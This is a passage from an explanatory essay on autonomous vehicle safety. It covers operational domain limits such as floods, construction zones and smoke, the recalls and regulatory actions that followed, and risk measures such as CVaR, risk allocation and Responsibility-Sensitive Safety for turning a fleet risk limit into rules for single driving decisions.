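$$\frac{0.72 + 0.27 + 0.10}{0.991} \approx 1.1$$

That is 10 percent over the limit. To bring the rate back to 1.0 by excluding more rain, the company would have to give up 55 percent of its heavy-rain hours, or about 5 percent of all hours. It might do better with a more sensitive flood warning. If the warning caught 99 percent of floods but also stopped the cars in a third of the heavy-rain hours, the rate would fall to 0.95 and the company would give up about 3 percent of all hours.

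The flood figure affects this sum the most and is the hardest to measure. California DMV rules require a light-duty vehicle to cover at least 50,000 test miles throughout its intended domain before its manufacturer can apply for deployment. At 30 mph, that takes about 1,700 hours. If 1 percent of those hours were in floods, the manufacturer would have 17 hours from which to estimate a rate of one death per 100,000 hours. If the true rate were five times as high, missing a tenth of the floods would raise the total to 1.5 instead of 1.1.

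### How the car finds the boundary

A car can check some boundaries against a map and a clock before it sets off. For others it relies on outside information, such as weather alerts and lists of closed roads. It has to detect the rest with its own sensors, sometimes in conditions that impair them.

In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, investigators break this last task into steps. They ask which conditions, among fog, glare, smoke and dust, the Full Self-Driving system recognises and drives through, which it recognises and hands over to the driver, and which it cannot recognise. For the handovers, they ask how long the system takes to recognise the condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, and how soon it alerts the driver. They also ask what the system uses to identify the problem, such as confidence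 scores or sensor checks.

Short delays add up. At 60 mph a car covers 27 metres a second. If the system takes one second to recognise fog and half a second to sound an alert, and the driver takes two and a half seconds to respond, the car travels about 107 metres before she brakes. That is too far if the fog hides a stopped car until it is 80 metres away.

The letter is part of an inquiry that began in October 2024. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three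 of the nine. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The defect is still only alleged. The agency suspects that drivers in these crashes may not have known the system was performing poorly.

### Floods, roadworks and smoke

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. The incident prompted Waymo to recall 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow for such water without stopping.

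As a first remedy, on the same day, Waymo stopped leaving the decision to the cars. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, while it worked on a final remedy. This works only if the warning comes before the flood. In Atlanta in May, an unoccupied car got stuck in a sudden downpour before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's internal triggers had taken effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. One rider told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that her taxi first got stuck while pulling over for safety in a flooded church parking lot. A flood limit therefore has to cover the places where a car may stop as well as the roads on its route.

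Waymo's other recall, of 3,871 vehicles, concerned closed roads and construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said that in the May events the system either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

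The second cause means the software was weighing the boundary against other dangers. This can be right, since a car should probably cross a line of cones to avoid hitting someone. But it turns a fixed limit into one more consideration, and engineers can give it too little weight. Waymo's update gave construction zones more weight, improved recognition of them, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo had suspended freeway driving in the meantime and began to resume it on 25 June.

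Despite the remedy, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US 101 on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety and noted that they had come after corrective action (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, though it says the construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. The ban in effect replaced a boundary that the cars kept missing, the edge of a construction zone, with one they can check on a map.

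On 20 June an unoccupied Zoox car encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones marking its boundary. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and reversed with guidance from a remote worker. The firefighters then put out cones. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of the kind, but it recalled all 105 vehicles running the software and updated them.

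A week before that recall, the top US auto safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). A human driver who can't see into smoke has a reason to stop even if she doesn't know there is a fire. A domain can likewise set a minimum distance that the car must be able to see, whatever is blocking its view.

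None of these reports gives a miss rate like the one-tenth in the example, because they record the floods and roadworks that cars entered but not how many the cars recognised and avoided. The seven cars that entered roadworks in one night could be most of those that came near the site or a small fraction of them, and each case would call for a different remedy.

### Limits on purpose

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's 2026 rules, describes several limits that depend on what a vehicle is for. For example, a driverless heavy truck may use a local road with a speed limit of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres and fuel stations. The department wanted to limit detours through residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres. It classes this rule as a restriction on the operational design domain,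 but the rule also limits the mission, because whether the truck may use the road depends on where it is going.

The rules also exclude vehicles carrying hazardous materials that require a warning placard, but allow ordinary goods such as household cleaners. A tanker of chlorine may be no more likely to crash than a truck full of furniture, but a crash could be far worse. They also bar most driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds from carrying passengers, with exceptions for small buses run by public bodies or universities.

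A mission scope can also limit urgency. If a company promises delivery within fifteen minutes, waiting behind the cyclist costs it money, and its engineers have a reason to program smaller gaps. A regulator could forbid such promises or require the car to ignore the deadline when planning its driving. The car would still weigh ordinary delay against danger, but without a penalty for being late.

Drone regulators have gone further in deriving the permitted mission from the people it endangers. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment is a method written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, and European regulators use it for drone flights that carry more than minimal risk. It works roughly as follows:

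1. The operator describes the flight, including the route, the height and the drone.
2. The drone's size and speed and the number of people below determine a ground risk class. Measures such as flying when fewer people are about can lower it.
3. The airspace and the chance of meeting crewed aircraft determine an air risk class.
4. The two classes together give one of six assurance levels. A higher level demands more of the drone, the crew and the operator, and stronger evidence for all of it.

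A drone about a metre across would typically need level II to fly out of its pilot's sight over thinly populated farmland. The same drone, flying for the same purpose, would typically need level IV over a small town. The operator can improve the evidence or choose another route.

Waymo's domain has no comparable entry for how many people are on the street, although the risk to bystanders depends on it. This is partly because a taxi has to go where its passengers are, whereas a drone can often fly around a town. A car's operator could still set a lower speed for streets near a school when classes end, or avoid those streets at that time.

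Drone operators also have to plan for a drone crossing the boundary. The method requires space around the intended route where the crew can recover control, and a further buffer on the ground where the drone could fall. A road operator could copy this by closing the streets next to those that usually flood. After San Antonio, Waymo similarly changed its maps to exclude places with a raised risk of flooding, not only those already under water.

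### What narrow limits cost

People may still make the trips that a company's cars exclude. Suppose that in heavy rain human drivers cause 6 deaths per 10 million hours, twice as many as the company's cars. If the company stops running in heavy rain as well as in floods, its own rate falls from 1.0 to 0.8 deaths per 10 million hours, but total deaths can rise. Of every 10 million hours that people want to travel, 900,000 are in heavy rain. The company's cars would have caused 0.27 deaths in those hours, and human drivers cause 0.54 if everyone drives instead. The exclusion saves lives only if more than half of that travel doesn't happen or moves to something safe, such as a train.

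Floods are different because the cars are much worse than the alternative. Even if human drivers caused 20 deaths per 10 million hours on flooded roads, the cars' rate of 100 would justify keeping them off those roads. Whether to exclude a condition should therefore depend on what people would do without the car. A limit on the fleet's own death rate instead encourages the company to exclude any condition with above-average risk, because that makes its record look better. A regulator who asked only for that record would miss the harm to people the company had turned away.

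The freeway ban has a similar drawback. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says that losing freeways could change the cars' routes, the length of rides and their price compared with Uber or Lyft. The ban also puts the cars on surface streets, where there are more pedestrians and cyclists. It may still be right, because workers in a freeway construction zone have little protection from a fast-moving car, but a full assessment would include the added danger on surface streets.

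By 25 May 2026 Waymo had suspended service in six US cities after its cars drove onto flooded roads, as Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, called a pause responsible in the short term, in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. He added that a robotaxi service can't stop for bad weather in the long term, because the rest of the world has to keep working. On 18 November Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during another storm. By then two of its cars had already been in the way on flooded San Francisco streets, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. (What a car should do once it finds itself outside its domain is the subject of "Going on, slowing down, stopping or asking for help".)

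Narrow limits also leave gaps. A rain forecast would not warn of a flood with a cause other than weather, such as a burst water main. The AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to such a flood and got no answer. Regulators could require domains to list what is allowed and exclude everything else. That would settle who was at fault afterwards, but the car would still have to recognise that the water ahead was not on the list. Streetsblog's contributor therefore wants manufacturers to demonstrate what a vehicle does both in the exceptional conditions they have identified and when its confidence drops.

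### Whether urgency should widen the limits

If a calculated risk depends on the benefit, an urgent trip should sometimes justify more risk than an ordinary one. Suppose the company has excluded heavy rain, and a rider with chest pain asks for a fifteen-minute trip to hospital in a downpour. At 3 deaths per 10 million hours, the trip has about a 1 in 13 million chance of killing someone. If waiting for an ambulance would raise her chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, refusing the trip is clearly more dangerous. Bystanders might accept this exception too, since the risk to them is tiny and any of them could need the ride one day.

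On flooded roads the same calculation can mislead, because it leaves out the risk of being stranded. The chance of a death from driving is still only one in 400,000. But if there is a 5 percent chance that the car stalls in the water, and being stranded adds 5 percentage points to her chance of dying, the trip adds 2.5 in 1,000, more than twice the danger of waiting. Her urgent need to arrive doesn't make the car any better at crossing water. A company can therefore consider exceptions for conditions that its cars can handle at somewhat higher risk, but it has little reason to make them for conditions in which the cars don't work.

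The rider shouldn't have the final say, because part of the risk falls on other people and the car can't check what she claims. People who were late for a flight would soon start using a "this is urgent" button. The company has more information, but it earns money from each trip it accepts. A remote worker shouldn't improvise either. Streetsblog's contributor suggests defining which actions remote helpers may authorise, logging those actions, and making it possible to withdraw that authority quickly.

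California's rules make it much easier to narrow the limits than to widen them. Waymo can restrict its cars at any time. The California DMV can impose limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, and local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of the closed area. Widening the limits is slower because even a change to the days of operation requires a permit modification, with further requirements for test miles, safety arguments and documents, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

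This asymmetry makes sense for ordinary business, since wrongly closing a street usually does less harm than wrongly opening one. It suits emergencies less well, because nobody can get a permit modified while a patient waits. Evacuations are harder still, because thousands of people, many without cars, may need rides during a wildfire, and one shared error in heavy smoke could strand much of the fleet on the escape route.

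European aviation law leaves police, firefighting and search-and-rescue flights to national governments, so an urgent public purpose can change who regulates a drone flight. A road regulator could similarly approve a few exceptions in advance, after testing, and name the officials who may use them. An ambulance dispatcher who had confirmed the emergency could then allow an autonomous car to make one trip through heavy rain at reduced speed, but not on flooded streets.

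## Turning the limit into a rule for single decisions

Even on an ordinary trip in permitted weather, the car behind the cyclist has to decide whether to pull out. A limit such as one death per 10 million hours of driving doesn't settle that, because the decision takes only a second or two and almost always nobody gets hurt either way. Engineers therefore have to turn the limit into something software can calculate for a single gap in traffic.

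### One planning cycle

Driving software usually plans in a loop that repeats several times a second. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, describe one such loop, which they tested on recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. For the cyclist, a cycle would run roughly as follows:

1. The software takes the positions and recent movements of the car and the road users nearby (at most 12 moving ones in Chang and Ahmed's tests) and predicts several possible futures. In one the cyclist keeps her line, and in another she swings out round a puddle.
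2. It generates candidate paths, in this case 15, each covering the next four seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. Some pull out, some stay behind the cyclist and some brake.
3. For each path and each predicted future, it calculates how close the car would come to everyone else, and from that it estimates the chance of a collision. An engineer who also wants severity has to add the likely impact speed and who would be hit.
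4. It discards the paths that break a fixed limit and scores the rest, with penalties for danger, slow progress and discomfort.
5. The car follows the best path for a fraction of a second.
6. New sensor data arrive, and the loop starts again.

Some planners don't use probabilities. In *Explicit Motion Risk Representation*, Xiao, Dufek and Murphy score a tethered drone's path by adding up penalties for things like sharp turns, nearby obstacles and the length of tether paid out. A higher total means the drone is less likely to finish the path, but the total is not a probability. A planner can therefore use it to rank two paths, but not to check whether either one meets a limit of one in 10 million.

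### Four ways to judge a path

Suppose each path leads to a cost $Z$, which is zero if nothing goes wrong and higher for worse crashes. Engineers commonly use four ways to turn the possible costs into a decision:

- Expected cost, $E[Z]$, adds up each possible cost times its probability, like the sum that Goodall wrote down for a car choosing between paths.
- A chance constraint caps the probability of a named bad event, for example $P(\text{collision}) \le \Delta$. It removes paths but doesn't rank those that remain.
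- Value at risk is the lowest cost that the path has at most a probability $\alpha$ of exceeding: $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}$.
- Conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes: $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_s(Z)\,ds$.

Take some new invented figures for the wet road. Overtaking has a one-in-a-billion chance of a head-on crash that kills someone, which the engineers rate as a cost of 100. Following has a one-in-10-million chance of a slow collision that injures the cyclist, which they rate as 2. (How much each person's harm should count is a matter for "Dividing risk between passengers and other road users".)

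| Rule | Overtaking | Following | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost per billion encounters | 100 | 200 | Overtaking |
| Collision cap of 1 in 100 million | passes | fails | Overtaking |
| Value at risk, worst 100-millionth | 0 | 2 | Overtaking |
| Conditional value at risk, worst billionth | 100 | 2 | Following |
| Conditional value at risk, worst ten-millionth | 1 | 2 | Overtaking |
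| Worst case | 100 | 2 | Following |

The two rows for conditional value at risk differ because crashes make up a different share of each tail when the car overtakes. The worst billionth of outcomes consists entirely of fatal crashes, so the average is 100. The worst ten-millionth is a hundred times as large, and in 99 percent of it nothing happens, so the average falls to 1. When the car follows, both tails consist entirely of slow collisions, so the average stays at 2. The car should therefore follow if the tail is smaller than one in 20 million and overtake if it is larger.

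Which tail to use is a value judgement about how much weight to give a rare death against more frequent injuries, and an engineer cannot settle it by measuring the road. Over a billion such encounters, overtaking kills one person on average and following injures 100. The earlier argument about fleets, that a designer should be close to risk-neutral about independent encounters, supports using expected cost or a large tail here.

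Someone may still prefer following because she thinks a death is more than 50 times as bad as the cyclist's injury, the ratio built into the costs, and not because she is averse to risk. If she puts the ratio above 100, expected cost also favours following. It seems better to state that judgement in the severity scale than to get the same result by adjusting the tail, because a regulator can more easily question "one death equals 50 injuries" than a choice between two very small fractions.

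The cap and value at risk have a different weakness. If the oncoming vehicle were a full bus and the crash cost 10,000 instead of 100, both would still give the same result for overtaking. Majumdar and Pavone, in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not when outcomes range from mild to terrible.

### Axioms for a measure of risk

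Majumdar and Pavone borrow an approach from finance, where researchers had listed the properties that any sensible measure of risk should have. The approach has had practical effects there. In 2014 the international committee that writes banking rules replaced value at risk with conditional value at risk in its guidelines for assessing market risk.

To adapt the idea to robots, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that demands a deposit before anyone may operate a robot. The deposit has to cover what the robot might cost, and its size is the robot's risk. They assume that all costs are in money and propose six axioms:

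- Monotonicity: if one car costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a fixed extra cost, such as a toll, raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no larger a deposit than the two separately, because one may do well when the other fails.
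- Comonotone additivity: if the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, there is no such discount.
- Law invariance: two tasks with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

A table in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) shows which common measures meet these axioms. With one correction, the failures are:

| Measure | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | none |
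| Worst case | none |
| Conditional value at risk | none |
| Standard semi-deviation (penalises results worse than the average) | comonotone additivity |
| Value at risk | subadditivity |
| Entropic risk (weights high costs exponentially) | positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean plus variance | monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |

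The correction concerns mean plus variance, a popular risk measure in robotics. The original table lists it as meeting only law invariance, but it also meets translation invariance, because adding a fixed toll raises the mean by the same amount and doesn't change the variance.

The serious flaw in using the mean plus the variance is that it is not monotonic. Suppose one way of controlling a robot costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. Nobody should choose the second, which never costs less and sometimes costs more. But the mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and about 3.44 for the second, so a robot minimizing this measure would choose the second because its costs vary less.

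Value at risk can fail more dangerously. One option leads to a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. The other leads to a loss of 1, 1.99 or 10,000,000,000, with the same probabilities. At a level of 30 percent, the value at risk is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second. A robot that minimizes value at risk would therefore choose the second option, accepting a 20 percent chance of catastrophe to reduce the middle loss by 0.01.

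Value at risk is not subadditive, so the figure for a whole trip can exceed the sum of the figures for its individual manoeuvres. If two manoeuvres each have a 0.8-in-100-million chance of a crash, each has a value at risk of zero at the level of one in 100 million. Together they have a 1.6-in-100-million chance, which exceeds that level, so the pair's value at risk is above zero.

The axioms exclude some bad measures but leave a very wide choice. Expected cost meets all six, and so does worst-case cost, which would never let a car drive. Majumdar and Pavone point out that every measure meeting all six is a weighted mix of conditional values at risk over different tails. The formula that Thoma takes from Buchak belongs to this family if utility is negative cost and the risk function curves as it does in both earlier examples. So the axioms don't settle whose caution the car should follow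 or how cautious it should be.

Two of the assumptions are also open to challenge. Expressing every cost in money requires putting a price on a death, which raises all the difficulties of the value of a statistical life. Positive homogeneity doesn't let the risk measure treat large disasters as disproportionately bad, so someone who thinks a crash that kills 20 people is more than 20 times as bad as a crash that kills one would have to build that into the costs. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity make sense for low-level control, such as keeping a walking robot upright while it looks at a target, since the robot can't do the two tasks separately.

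### From an hourly limit to one manoeuvre

Suppose the regulator's limit is 1 in 10 million per hour, and the car makes 30 manoeuvres in a 20-minute trip. An equal share for each manoeuvre is:

$$\frac{10^{-7}\ \text{per hour} \times \tfrac{1}{3}\ \text{hour}}{30} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-9}$$

The limit for a single decision is about 1.1 in a billion. If it counts only deaths, overtaking the cyclist is just within the limit, with a risk of 1 in a billion. Following her adds no risk of death, because the slow collision would injure her but not kill her. If an engineer applies the same limit to all collisions, the risk from following is about 90 times the limit, and the car isn't allowed to stay behind her. The limit therefore needs a precise definition of the event it covers, and a limit on deaths needs a separate limit on injuries alongside it.

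The share also depends on how the engineer divides the trip. With 60 manoeuvres instead of 30, it falls to about 0.56 in a billion, and the risk of overtaking now exceeds it. If she gives a share to every planning cycle, and the car replans ten times a second, the trip has 12,000 cycles and each gets less than 3 in a trillion.

If the cap on each step's risk isn't derived from a limit for the whole trip, the total risk can be far too high. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) warns that an acceptable risk at every step may add up to an unacceptable one over the whole mission. For example, a one-in-a-million risk per cycle comes to about 1.2 percent over 12,000 independent cycles.

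#### Spending the budget where it helps

Equal shares are simple but wasteful. In 2008 Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed treating risk as a limited resource and using it where it brings the most benefit, a method called risk allocation. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, explain it with a racing car that may have at most a 0.1 percent chance of hitting a wall. A driver who keeps the same distance from the wall throughout wastes part of that allowance, because going close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight. A better plan leaves wide margins on the straights and takes most of the risk at the corner.

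Suppose 28 of the 30 manoeuvres on the 20-minute trip are routine and need a risk allowance of only 0.5 in a billion each. Together they use 14 in a billion of the trip's budget of about 33 in a billion, which leaves nearly 10 in a billion for each of the other two. If those are overtakes, each can have almost nine times its equal share without putting the trip over budget.

Software can find such a division by trial and improvement. It plans a path with an initial division, then moves surplus allowance from places where the car doesn't need all of it to places where a tight limit forces a slower path. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) notes that Ono and Williams's procedure needs an initial path that meets every individual limit, and proposes a variant that gives the surplus to the limits a path breaks.

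Some constraints need no risk allowance. To avoid a parked van, for example, a car only has to stay on one safe side of it. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021) therefore sets the risk for the other sides to zero. How the allowance is divided can make a large difference. In a simulation with a 3 percent limit in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), equal shares left the true chance of failure far below the limit, while the iterative method brought it very close to the limit.

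A planner that takes risks where they save the most time will tend to impose them on whoever is slowing the car down, which on the wet road is the cyclist. She may bear most of the risk even when the trip as a whole is within its risk budget.

#### Why adding probabilities is cautious

All of this relies on a simple fact known as Boole's inequality. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances:

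$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } A_N) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots + P(A_N)$$

The trip therefore stays within the budget if the shares add up to it, whether or not the events are related. This rule is somewhat too cautious, because the sum counts an outcome twice if two of the bad events happen together. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the sum overstates the risk. If the events can't happen together, the sum is exact. If they are independent and the limit is 1 percent, the true risk is still above 0.99 percent. If any one failure always brings all the others, the true risk is only the sum divided by the number of events.

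They expect most real problems to be near the exact end. That seems right for two separate obstacles, but less so for the same obstacle checked every tenth of a second. A predicted path that overlaps the cyclist at 2.0 seconds will usually overlap her at 2.1 seconds too. If the overlap lasts ten steps, adding up the risk at each step counts one crash about ten times, and the car may refuse a gap that is well within its budget.

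### How replanning can renew the budget

A car that replans several times a second can exceed its risk budget even if every plan stays within it. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a racetrack that has two sharp curves. The car has a 10 percent chance of crashing on the first curve at 100 mph and the same chance on the second at 90 mph, but it is safe on both at 70 mph. The designers allow a total crash risk of 10 percent across the two curves.

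The best plan within that cap is to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70. If the car gets round the first curve, the software plans again and applies the 10 percent cap to the rest of the route. The new plan doesn't count the risk already taken, so the car takes the second curve at 90. The total chance of a crash is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$, almost twice the cap. A car that plans $N$ steps ahead can take up to $N$ times the intended risk.

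The regulator's limit covers all the cars that set out, including those that crashed at the first curve. If each survivor starts with a fresh allowance, the fleet's rate will be above the limit. This is true even though the risk at the first curve is over for the survivors, and their next decision, taken alone, depends only on how dangerous the next curve is.

Conditional value at risk has a related problem. Suppose the car will learn in one second, with equal probability, that it faces either a sure loss of 2 or a one-in-four chance of losing 4. The average over the worst half of outcomes will then be 2 in either case, but calculated now, it is 2.5. With a limit of 2, the software would reject a plan that it is certain to find acceptable a second later. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* discusses a similar example and recommends applying the measure one step at a time, working back from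 the end. This removes the contradiction, but the resulting number is hard to interpret, and an engineer would struggle to explain it to a regulator.

Huang and colleagues propose keeping a running total of risk instead. The software starts with a fixed risk budget, adds a small allowance at each step if the designers want one, and subtracts the risk of each action the car takes, including the risk of having to make an emergency stop at the next step. If no plan fits within the remaining budget, the car stops.

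They compared this with other planners in 1,000 simulated trials at a T-junction, where a vehicle was turning across the car's path and the limit was a 1 percent chance of collision. The planner with the running account collided in 1.0 percent of trials, and one that made optimistic assumptions about its later observations collided in 1.5 percent. An ordinary replanner collided in only 0.1 percent, because in practice it is often overcautious. It also faced only one risky event per trial, so it could not use the risk budget twice. In a harder simulation with a limit of one in a million, there were no collisions in 1,000 trials, but that is far too few to test such a limit. The team also ran the method on a real truck, with virtual vehicles as obstacles.

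Huang and colleagues consider it a merit that their planner used its whole risk allowance. A regulator who applies ALARP, the duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, might disagree. At the T-junction, the ordinary replanner had a tenth as many collisions as theirs, and its score for driving efficiency was only about 0.6 percent worse, barely more than the margin of error. The allowance is the most risk a car may take, and a planner that always uses all of it misses chances to lower the risk with little loss of efficiency.

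The method also counts a stationary vehicle as safe. That may be reasonable in the trailer yards where the team tested it, but on the wet road, stopping shifts the danger to the drivers behind. (What the car should do instead is a question for "Going on, slowing down, stopping or asking for help".)

### A rule without probabilities

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, start from the way people judge drivers. The law expects a driver to take reasonable care, which includes allowing for reasonable mistakes by others but not for everything they could physically do. In Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, they turn this into a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It has five rules:

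1. Never run into the back of another road user.
2. Leave others enough room when you move in front of them.
3. Right of way is something others give you, and you may not take it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

For the first rule, the formula gives the smallest safe distance between a car at speed $v_r$ and a vehicle ahead at speed $v_f$:

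$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max brake}}} \right]_+$$

Here $\rho$ is the response time of the car behind, $a_{\text{accel}}$ is the maximum acceleration allowed during that time, and $a_{\text{min brake}}$ is the weakest braking it will apply afterwards. $a_{\text{max brake}}$ is the hardest braking expected from the vehicle ahead. The first three terms give the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last term subtracts the distance the vehicle ahead travels while stopping. The small plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

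Suppose the car follows the cyclist on the wet road, both at 5 metres per second (18 km/h). The car responds in half a second, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 3 m/s² or more. The engineers assume that the cyclist will brake at no more than 5 m/s². The safe distance is then $2.5 + 0.25 + 6 - 2.5 = 6.25$ metres.

If the gap becomes smaller than this, the car must brake at the stated rate once its response time has passed, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always follows this rule never hits a vehicle ahead, as long as that vehicle doesn't brake harder than assumed or go backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks this claim for movement along the lane, using software that verifies proofs.

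For vehicles meeting head-on in one lane, a second formula adds the distances each needs to stop. Suppose the car overtakes at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) towards another car at the same speed, with the same response time and acceleration for both. If the overtaking car brakes at 3 m/s² and the car in its proper lane brakes more gently, at 2 m/s², the two must be at least 108 metres apart.

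These calculations use no probabilities and no risk budget that replanning could reset. The software can check the car against every other vehicle separately and apply the strictest result, which is much easier than predicting how they will all react to one another. After a crash, an investigator can compare the recorded distances with the formula and determine who broke the rule.

#### What the rule assumes

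Some risk remains, and it now depends on the parameter values. If the cyclist falls and slides to a halt at 10 m/s², the safe distance would have been 7.5 metres, and a car at 6.25 metres may hit her. Setting $a_{\text{max brake}}$ to infinity covers every possible fall and gives 8.75 metres, only 2.5 metres more at this speed. On a motorway, the same setting would require the car to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, and traffic could not flow normally.

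Somebody therefore has to decide how unlikely a fall or a sudden stop must be before the car may ignore it, which resembles choosing a chance constraint. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and snow. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a society accepts. One advantage of a public rule about how hard people brake is that a cyclists' organisation could understand and argue about it.

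The guarantee is only that the car will not cause a crash, so people could still get hurt. The fifth rule reduces this risk by requiring the car to avoid, when it safely can, crashes that would be someone else's fault. The fourth rule would apply to the Waymo car passing the double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, but the speed it allowed would depend on how fast the engineers assumed a hidden child might run out.

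RSS also works only if the car correctly detects where everyone is. Its inventors aim for one death per billion hours of driving from all causes, including sensor errors, which is 100 times as strict as the EU's indicative figure. They estimate that human drivers cause one death per million hours. At 30 mph that is one death per 30 million miles, about three times the recent American rate, so the improvement would be closer to three-hundredfold than the thousandfold they promise. They hope to meet the target with independent sensing systems that would rarely miss the same object.

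Engineers can combine the two approaches. The planner could discard any candidate path that comes closer than the safe distance, and choose among the rest by expected cost within the risk budget. The safe-distance formula would protect against badly estimated probabilities, and the budget would cover dangers that the formula assumes won't happen, such as a fall.

### When the probabilities are wrong

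The usefulness of a risk budget depends on how accurately the software estimates risk. Planners often assume, as Ono and colleagues do in their method, that prediction errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, because this lets them convert a probability into a distance. Suppose the error in the car's estimate of its sideways gap to the cyclist has a standard deviation of 25 centimetres. To keep the chance of touching her below 1.1 in a billion, the car needs a margin of about six standard deviations, or 1.5 metres.

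If the true standard deviation is 30 centimetres, the same 1.5 metres is only five standard deviations, and the chance of touching her is about 1 in 3.5 million, more than 250 times the budget. By comparison, giving the overtake nearly nine times its equal share of the budget would reduce the margin by only about 9 centimetres. Measuring the errors properly would therefore improve safety much more than fine-tuning the budget.

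The bell curve may also have the wrong shape. Nobody has enough data to know how often errors of six standard deviations occur, and a fall or a missed detection is a different kind of event from an ordinary wobble. Suppose the software has a one-in-a-million chance of missing the cyclist altogether, and one in ten of those misses kills her. Those misses alone create a 1 in 10 million risk of death, which is 90 times the budget, whatever margin the planner calculates.

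#### Bounding the error from past cases

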